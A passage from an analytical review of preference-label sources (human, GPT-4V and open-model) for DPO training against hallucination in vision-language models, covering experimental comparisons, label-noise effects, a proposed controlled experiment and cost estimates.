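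Across the two experiments, agreement alone is a poor predictor of the trained model's hallucination rate. Labels with 96.7% agreement led to a rate of 20.6% in one experiment and 13.3% in the other. Labels with 83.3% agreement led to a lower rate (27.1%) than OmniLMM's labels did with 90.0% agreement (33.0%). The experiments presumably differed in the amount of data or the number of training rounds.

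Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a separate test of label quality in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. Their method, SENTINEL, has LLaVA 1.5 7B write several candidates for the next sentence of a description. A program lists the objects in each candidate, and two open object detectors look for them in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it mentions an object that neither detector finds, and as clean if both detectors find all its objects. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. Each preference pair consists of a clean and a hallucinated continuation of the same text.

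Changing the detector changes the labels but not the model that writes the sentences:

| Detector | Object HalBench, response-level rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO World together | 6.6% |

Peng and colleagues observed that OmDet often detects objects that aren't there, so hallucinated sentences can be labeled as clean. Requiring two detectors to agree removes many of these mistakes and roughly halved the rate that either detector achieved alone.

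In the main experiment, the method ignored objects on which the detectors disagreed, and the hallucination rate was 4.3%. Treating these objects as present raised the rate to 10.3%, and treating them as absent raised it to 8.3%. Claim-level scoring in RLAIF-V has no such filter, so a claim that the labeler narrowly accepts counts the same as one it accepts with high confidence.

These results probably overstate how much label errors matter in ordinary DPO. SENTINEL adds each clean sentence to the text that the model continues, so one wrong label also affects later pairs. The experiments cover only objects, and Peng and colleagues don't report how accurate each detector's labels were. But the experiments do show that labels from different open models can lead to very different results even when the same model writes all the responses.

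### Better responses, worse model

Human-written text can make the preferred responses more accurate and the trained model worse. Yu and colleagues found this when they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the prompts from RLHF-V in three ways:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | The uncorrected response, from another model | 28.5% | 76.4% |
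| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5's own, chosen by LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA 1.5's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |

Yu and colleagues believe that substituting the human text made the feedback more precise and the preferred responses better. However, the hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%.

They offer two explanations. First, a person's edit of another model's text differs from LLaVA 1.5's own response in phrasing as well as facts, so when the two are paired for training, the model may learn the phrasing. Second, corrections of other models' responses may target errors that LLaVA 1.5 seldom makes.

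Neither explanation accounts for both poor results. Style can't easily explain the 28.5%, because a correction keeps most of the original response's wording. Unfamiliar mistakes can't explain the 25.7%, because the rejected responses in that condition contained LLaVA 1.5's own mistakes. Each explanation could be right for one condition. A simpler possibility is that LLaVA 1.5 would rarely have written the preferred response in either condition, and that it is hard to train a model to write such text with DPO.

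This test compares different sets of responses rather than different labelers. People didn't rank LLaVA 1.5's own responses in any condition, so the test can't show whether they would have done better or worse than LLaVA-NeXT. Yu and colleagues also don't say how many pairs or training rounds each condition had. The human corrections did help, cutting the rate almost in half from 54.5%, even though they were made to other models' responses.

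Yu and colleagues also found that adding either the RLHF-V corrections or the HA-DPO pairs to their RLAIF-V data reduced hallucination on Object HalBench further than the RLAIF-V data did alone. They conclude that the sources complement each other. But they had no control with the same number of extra open-model pairs, so the benefit may have come from having more data rather than from the kind of data added.

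### Human and GPT-4V data at equal size

RLHF-V and VLFeedback differ greatly in size, so Li and colleagues also compared them at about 1,400 pairs each. They chose 1,400 VLFeedback prompts at random and paired each prompt's highest-ranked response with its lowest-ranked one. They trained one model on these pairs and another on RLHF-V's human corrections.

At this size, the human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on two tests of general ability, MME cognition and MM-Vet. The GPT-4V pairs were better for general ability. They clearly improved MME perception and also helped on MM-Vet, while MMHal-Bench and MME cognition stayed about the same.

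Li and colleagues attribute the losses from RLHF-V to its narrow scope. Training on each dataset mainly improved performance on what that dataset covered. Fu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with SeVa, a preference dataset of mostly questions and answers. Training on it raised LLaVA 1.5's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions from 74.5 to 84.1, but the hallucination rate in the model's image descriptions rose from 51.2% to 54.6%.

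The experiment is better evidence about the datasets than about the labelers. GPT-4V's labels are probably more accurate than usual on these pairs, since the best and worst of at least four responses are easy to tell apart. The small sample also puts VLFeedback at a disadvantage. It uses 1.7% of the prompts, and Li and colleagues found almost no improvement from less than a fifth of the full dataset. The gain in MME perception from so few pairs is therefore surprising, and pairing only the best and worst responses may have made each pair more useful.

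Li and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, and their main experiments used 256 pairs per step. If this comparison used the same batch size, each model saw its 1,400 pairs about 180 times. That much repetition may have exaggerated the strengths and weaknesses of both datasets.

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), which introduced POVID, the model trained on the human-labeled RLHF-V data also outscored the one trained on VLFeedback on all four reported measures, by 1.8 to 6.8 points. The two datasets again differ in their responses as well as their labelers.

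### How much the source of the responses matters

Yang and colleagues argue that the source of the responses explains most of the differences between methods. They divide the methods into those that insert errors into good responses (POVID), those that correct a model's errors (RLHF-V, HA-DPO and HSA-DPO), and those that rank a model's own responses (RLAIF-V). In their tests on LLaVA 1.5 7B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 50.7% for POVID, 54.0% for HA-DPO and 16.0% for RLAIF-V. They attribute RLAIF-V's lower rate to its on-policy pairs. The methods also differed in their labelers, amounts of data and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

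More recent papers make the same argument. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) uses almost the same grouping and argues that self-generated pairs succeed because both responses are on-policy. *P²-DPO* (2026) makes a stronger theoretical case, arguing that if the reference model gives the preferred response almost no probability, that response's implicit reward goes to infinity and the gradient vanishes.

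That overstates the problem, because every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely its responses are, and loses it only as training proceeds. Suppose a human correction starts with a probability of one in $10^{30}$ and its log-probability rises by 20, while the rejected response stays where it was. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls from 0.05 to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-0.1 \times 20) = 0.1 \times 0.119 \approx 0.012$$

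The weight has fallen by three-quarters, but the correction still has a probability of only about one in $10^{21}$. Learning slows long before the model is likely to write the correction.

A response is off-policy if some of its words are very unlikely given the text before them, not simply because its total probability is low. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a 60% chance, the whole response has a probability of about one in $10^{22}$, even though the model could easily have produced it. Yang and colleagues define on-policy responses by a threshold on total probability, but they sensibly measure the average log-probability per token.

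Their own experiment supports a moderate version of the argument. All the models below learned from GPT-4V's corrections, and the only difference within a row is whether the team first fine-tuned the model on the corrected and reference responses:

| Model and amount of data | Object HalBench without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, 2,400 samples | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, 4,800 samples | 23.0% | 13.0% |
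| LLaVA 1.5 13B, 2,400 samples | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B, 4,800 samples | 32.7% | 16.3% |

For both models, half the data with fine-tuning worked better than all the data without it. Fine-tuning, which didn't change the labels, therefore helped more than doubling the number of labels.

Fine-tuning makes the corrections more likely, but it also directly teaches the model to imitate good responses, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. For the 7B model, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 55.7% to 28.0% before any DPO.

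DPO without fine-tuning also lowered the 7B model's rate to 23.0%, below what fine-tuning alone achieved, even though DPO supposedly can't learn from improbable corrections. Yang and colleagues found that it barely changed the probability of the corrected responses, so it probably worked mainly by making the model's own rejected responses less likely.

In SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in every pair, replacing the model's own phrasing but keeping the facts and errors. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. AMBER accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.0%, and the MM-Vet score from 32.6 to 31.3. GPT-4's wording therefore did little harm when both sentences used it. In the RLAIF-V test, where only the preferred response came from another source, the hallucination rate rose by more than 15 points. A mismatch within the pair may be a bigger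 problem than text the model wouldn't have written.

OmniLMM's pairs worked for training other models, which is also evidence that pairs don't strictly have to be on-policy. But OmniLMM wrote both responses in each pair, so their styles matched, and its mistakes resemble LLaVA 1.5's.

Mixing the two kinds of data can work well. Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on HA-DPO's data, whose preferred responses GPT-4 had corrected, with and without 6,000 SENTINEL pairs:

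| Training data | Object HalBench | AMBER F1 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 78.0 | 30.6 |
| HA-DPO and 6,000 SENTINEL pairs | 8.0% | 84.2 | 33.5 |
| 8,600 SENTINEL pairs | 4.3% | 79.3 | 32.6 |

Most of the improvement on Object HalBench evidently came from the SENTINEL pairs, since training on them alone gave better results there than mixing them with HA-DPO pairs. The mixture did best on AMBER's yes/no questions and MM-Vet, perhaps because HA-DPO includes question-and-answer pairs as well as descriptions. SENTINEL's labels differ from HA-DPO's in several ways, so on-policy responses alone don't explain the drop from 37.0% to 8.0%.

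*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* compared fixed POVID pairs with pairs generated during training, using one base model, LLaVA 1.6 7B. A mixture of the two consistently beat either alone. On-policy responses seem to be very helpful, but a model can still learn things from outside responses that its own samples don't contain.

### What random label errors do

Researchers can measure the effect of label accuracy directly by flipping a known share of labels and training on the result. The studies below did this with text-only models, so they show how DPO handles wrong labels in general but don't test wrong labels about images.

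*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that DPO tolerates a good deal of random error. The test was the trained model's win rate against PaLM 2-L, a Google language model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.7% |
| DPO, 10% of labels flipped | 83.0% |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 81.5% |
| DPO, 30% flipped | 79.6% |

When the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the gap between correct and wrong labels fell from 80 percentage points to 40, but the model kept 90% of its improvement.

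Noisier labels do more damage to training. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), DPO's accuracy at identifying preferred responses fell from 63.6% with no added label flips to 55.2% with 40% of labels flipped. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. A version of DPO designed to resist noise did better at both levels, scoring 66.2% and 58.8%.

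Real datasets contain wrong labels even before an experiment flips any. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared 8,000 labels from UltraFeedback, a text-only preference dataset, with those of an independent reward model, and the two differed on 22.9% of pairs. Some of those differences must be the reward model's mistakes, but an experiment that flips 20% of the labels in such data probably compares moderate noise with heavier noise, which would make label accuracy look less important than it is.

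Detecting wrong labels during training is possible but difficult. PLC-DPO estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and reduces its influence accordingly. With 20% of labels flipped, the average estimate was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The estimates distinguished the two groups, but on average they still rated a flipped label as slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

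Errors in hallucination labels may harm training more than random flips do. Switching from counting errors to dividing them by the number of claims reduced the surplus of right labels by about 40%, again assuming that a quarter of pairs are ties. The improvement on Object HalBench shrank by a third, from 41 points to 27. In the text-only study, a larger reduction in the surplus reduced the improvement by only a tenth. The tasks are too different to compare precisely, but one would expect this contrast if the mistakes made by dividing by the number of claims consistently favored longer responses.

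### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on each of three sets of labels for the same pairs, one from people, one from a proprietary model and one from an open model. Long and colleagues came close when they compared an open model's labels with COCO's human annotations, but those labels recorded which objects were in each photograph, not judgments of responses.

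A proper comparison would sample several responses to each prompt from one model. All three labelers would then judge the same pairs of responses, choosing the one with fewer false statements or declaring a tie. The model would be trained separately on each labeler's set, with the same loss, the same number of pairs and several random seeds, since a single run can do well by chance.

Three additions would make the results easier to interpret:

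- **A reference set.** Several careful annotators would settle the right answer for a few hundred of the pairs, separately from the human labels used in training. This would give each labeler's accuracy by type of error, including that of ordinary human labeling.
- **Deliberately flipped labels.** Training on the best labels with 10%, 20% and 30% flipped at random would show how much accuracy is worth for this model. If an open model's labels did worse than random noise at the same error rate, its mistakes would be systematic.
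- **A change of responses.** Repeating the experiment with responses from other models would show whether the labeler or the source of the responses matters more.

People should judge the final responses, and the results should include how much of each image the model describes. Otherwise, a labeler could appear the most accurate only because its labels train the model to describe less.

The experiment would also need a larger test than the usual ones. Researchers would need about 1,100 descriptions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 20% and 25%, and Object HalBench has 300. The real difference may be smaller. If one labeler were right on 90% of pairs and another on 80%, and their errors were random, the text-only results suggest that using the second labeler would lose only about 4% of the improvement, or just over one percentage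 point of a 30-point fall in the hallucination rate. Detecting even a two-point difference would take about 6,500 descriptions per model.

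## What each kind of label costs

A preference pair costs about 30 cents if a crowdworker labels it, less than a cent if GPT-4V does, and perhaps two cents with RLAIF-V's open-model procedure on rented hardware. Open-model labels are far cheaper than human ones but not clearly cheaper than GPT-4V's. The open-model figure includes the cost of generating the responses, which the other two exclude, and the published price for GPT-4V's labels is probably too low.

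### Human labels

Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on the 10,000 human rankings for LLaVA-RLHF, or $0.30 each. In the VLFeedback paper, Li and colleagues list the price of those rankings as $0.50 each. They also write that GPT-4V's labels, at $0.004 per sample, cost about 1/45 as much as human labels, which would make the human price $0.18. The ratio would be 1/125 at the $0.50 in their table, and 1/75 at the $0.30 that Sun and colleagues report.

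All three ratios also compare different units. A sample in LLaVA-RLHF is one comparison of two responses, while a sample in VLFeedback is an instruction with four responses, which yields 4.85 usable pairs on average.

More careful human labeling costs more. Yu and colleagues paid an average of $10 an hour for the image descriptions in their RefoMB benchmark, and at that rate $0.30 buys less than two minutes of work. For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues' annotators took about eight minutes on a question with long responses, which would cost $1.33 at the same rate. If all 30,000 questions had taken that long, the project would have cost $40,000, or $0.33 for each of its 120,000 pairs. If the 50 annotators had worked full time for the two months, it would have cost closer to $160,000, or $1.33 per pair. Neither estimate includes pay for the eight specialists who checked the work.

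RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections have no published price. At $10 an hour, they would cost as much as LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 rankings if each correction took 13 minutes. The responses averaged 64 words, so each correction probably took less time than that, and the full set may have cost less than the rankings.

### GPT-4V labels at list price

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4V labels cost $0.0003 per score. Each query returns 12 scores, so labeling costs about $0.004 per instruction and about $330 for the whole dataset.

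The reported cost per query is hard to reconcile with the prices at the time. Li and colleagues described the first version of the dataset in December 2023, when it already had 80,258 of the final 82,385 instructions. When OpenAI introduced the model in November 2023, it charged $0.00765 for one 1080 by 1080 pixel image, almost twice the reported cost of an entire query. Text cost extra, and Microsoft's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision concepts* lists it at $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens.

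At those rates, and with four tokens for every three words, a typical query would cost about three cents:

| Part of the query | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Image, 1080 by 1080 pixels | 765 | $0.0077 |
| Rating guidelines, about 500 words | 670 | $0.0067 |
| Instruction and four responses, about 220 words | 290 | $0.0029 |
| Reasons for the 12 scores, about 330 words | 440 | $0.0132 |
| Total | 2,165 | $0.0305 |

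The length of the reasons is extrapolated from the four annotated responses in the paper, and the length of the responses is a guess. Smaller images cost less, but even with OpenAI's low-detail setting, which reduced an image to 85 tokens, the total would be about $0.024. At list price, $0.004 buys 400 input tokens, too few for the rating guidelines alone. The team may have had a discount, or the published figure may be a mistake.

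At three cents per instruction, labeling the dataset would cost about $2,500, or $0.0063 per pair. That is 1/48 of LLaVA-RLHF's $0.30, so the claim of "approximately 1/45" is about right per pair, though the match may be a coincidence.

This price covers only judging the responses, not generating them with the twelve models. If Li and colleagues sampled the models evenly, GPT-4V wrote about 27,000 responses, whose image inputs would add roughly $210 at the 1080-pixel price.

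In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page still listed the same rates, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, though OpenAI recommended newer models there. It also listed GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens, 1/67 of GPT-4 Turbo's input price. The saving on images is much smaller because OpenAI counts far more tokens per image for GPT-4o mini. That model also did worse than guessing on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

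### Whether open labels are cheaper

For the 7B model in RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues report 48 hours of data collection on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. This apparently covers all four rounds, with 16,000 instructions in total, so each instruction took 0.024 GPU-hours, or 86 seconds on one GPU. The cost depends on the rental price, which varies with the provider and the contract. The prices below are assumptions:

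| Price per GPU-hour | Whole run | Per instruction | Per pair, if there were 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $384 | $0.024 | $0.012 |
| $2 | $768 | $0.048 | $0.024 |
| $4 | $1,536 | $0.096 | $0.048 |

Labeling an instruction with an open model costs the same as GPT-4V's estimated list price if a GPU costs $1.27 an hour. For the cost per pair to match, the GPU would have to cost only $0.52 an hour. The per-pair comparison is a little unfair to RLAIF-V, which kept at most two pairs per instruction. Its labeler had already scored every response, so it could have kept more pairs without raising the labeling cost.

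The 48 hours also include writing the responses, and a second run gives a rough idea of how long that took. When OmniLMM 12B both wrote and judged the responses, data collection took 50 hours, even though the labeler was about a third the size of LLaVA-NeXT 34B. If computing time is proportional to model size and the two runs processed similar amounts of text, judging took at most half of the 48 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, judging would then cost no more than $0.024 per instruction, slightly less than GPT-4V's $0.030.

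So a 34B open labeler cost about as much as GPT-4V. A smaller labeler would be cheaper, but labels from the smaller OmniLMM produced a worse model. Setting up the claim splitter added 1.7 hours on the same machine, or about $27 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The cost of running an open judge depends on the hardware and how efficiently the software uses it. On a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, an open judge is cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo if it scores the four responses to an instruction in less than 55 seconds.

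### The price of a lower hallucination rate

A cheap label is a poor bargain if a model needs hundreds of thousands of them. The table below divides the cost of each set of labels by the fall in the hallucination rate on MHumanEval, where people judge the responses. It assumes $2 per GPU-hour and, for RLHF-V, five minutes per correction at $10 an hour:

| Model and labels | Cost of labels | Fall in hallucination rate | Cost per point |
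|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, RLAIF-V | $768 | 22.6 points | $34 |
| OmniLMM 12B, RLAIF-V | $800 | 17.1 points | $47 |
| Muffin 13B, RLHF-V corrections | $1,170 | 9.6 points | $120 |
| Silkie, VLFeedback at the reported price | $330 | 6.9 points | $48 |
| Silkie, VLFeedback at list price | $2,500 | 6.9 points | $360 |

The RLHF-V row counts only the improvement beyond what tuning on VQAv2 achieved. Silkie's figures are the least certain because its improvement is ten responses out of 146, which could be chance. VLFeedback's labels also cover helpfulness and safety, so some of the money went toward goals other than reducing hallucination.

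LLaVA-RLHF has no cost per point of reduction, because its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench didn't fall. MM-RLHF cost about $17,000 per point on Object HalBench even by the lower estimate, although reducing hallucination was only one of its aims.

GPT-4V's labels look like better value than open-model labels when the number of pairs is equal. In the comparison that trained LLaVA 1.5 this way, RLAIF-V's open-model labels reduced hallucination on Object HalBench by about twice as much as VLFeedback's GPT-4V labels. But at $2 per GPU-hour, RLAIF-V's labels cost almost four times as much per pair, so each point of reduction cost nearly twice as much. VLFeedback is expensive in the table mainly because Silkie used all 399,400 pairs.

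A larger dataset also costs more to train on. Training took up to 320 GPU-hours for Silkie (20 hours on 16 A100s), 48 for RLAIF-V's 7B model and less than 8 for RLHF-V. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is up to $640 for Silkie, $96 for RLAIF-V and under $16 for RLHF-V. Silkie's training may therefore have cost about twice the reported price of its labels.

A few weeks of an engineer's time would cost more than any of these datasets except MM-RLHF, so a team should probably choose the labels that take the least work to collect and check, even if they cost a few hundred dollars more.

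### Costs outside the price

On-policy training needs new labels for every new model. Repeating RLAIF-V's run costs another $768 at $2 per GPU-hour. GPT-4V could judge four responses to each of 16,000 instructions for about $490 at list price. Crowdworkers would charge about $9,600 for 32,000 pairs at LLaVA-RLHF's rate. They would also slow down a four-round procedure, because each round has to wait for the previous round's labels. RLAIF-V's data collection took about 12 hours per round, while MM-RLHF's human annotation took two months.

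A team can avoid some of this cost by training a model on the labels it already has, though the new labeler may be less accurate than the original. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, for example, learned from 10,000 rankings and then scored responses to 72,000 other prompts. HSA-DPO's detector, a 40B model according to Yu and colleagues, needed proprietary labels for only 6,000 image descriptions.

Li and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4V that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Anyone can still train on the published VLFeedback labels, but nobody can use the same labeler to judge a new model's responses or find out why it made a particular mistake. Having three people judge 200 pairs to check a successor's labels would cost about $180 at LLaVA-RLHF's rate, more than half of what Li and colleagues reported spending on the entire dataset. A team that uses an open labeler can keep the weights and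 repeat the procedure years later, as long as it also records the prompts and software settings.

**Terms of use.** OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. It is debatable whether a small research model trained on GPT-4V's preferences competes with OpenAI, but a company that plans to sell such a model has to consider the legal risk. Open weights can come with similar conditions. RLAIF-V's claim splitter is a version of Llama 3, and Meta's original Llama 3 license prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. A team that copies the procedure for a commercial product should check the license of every model in it, including the claim splitter.

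**Privacy.** Labeling with GPT-4V means sending every image to an outside company. This didn't matter for VLFeedback, which used images from existing research datasets, but it could rule out GPT-4V for patient scans or private photographs. Crowdsourcing has the same problem, because strangers would see the images. A hospital that can't let scans leave the building could have its own staff label them, at far more than $10 an hour, or run an open model on its own machines. The open model may be the only affordable choice there, even if GPT-4V costs less per pair.
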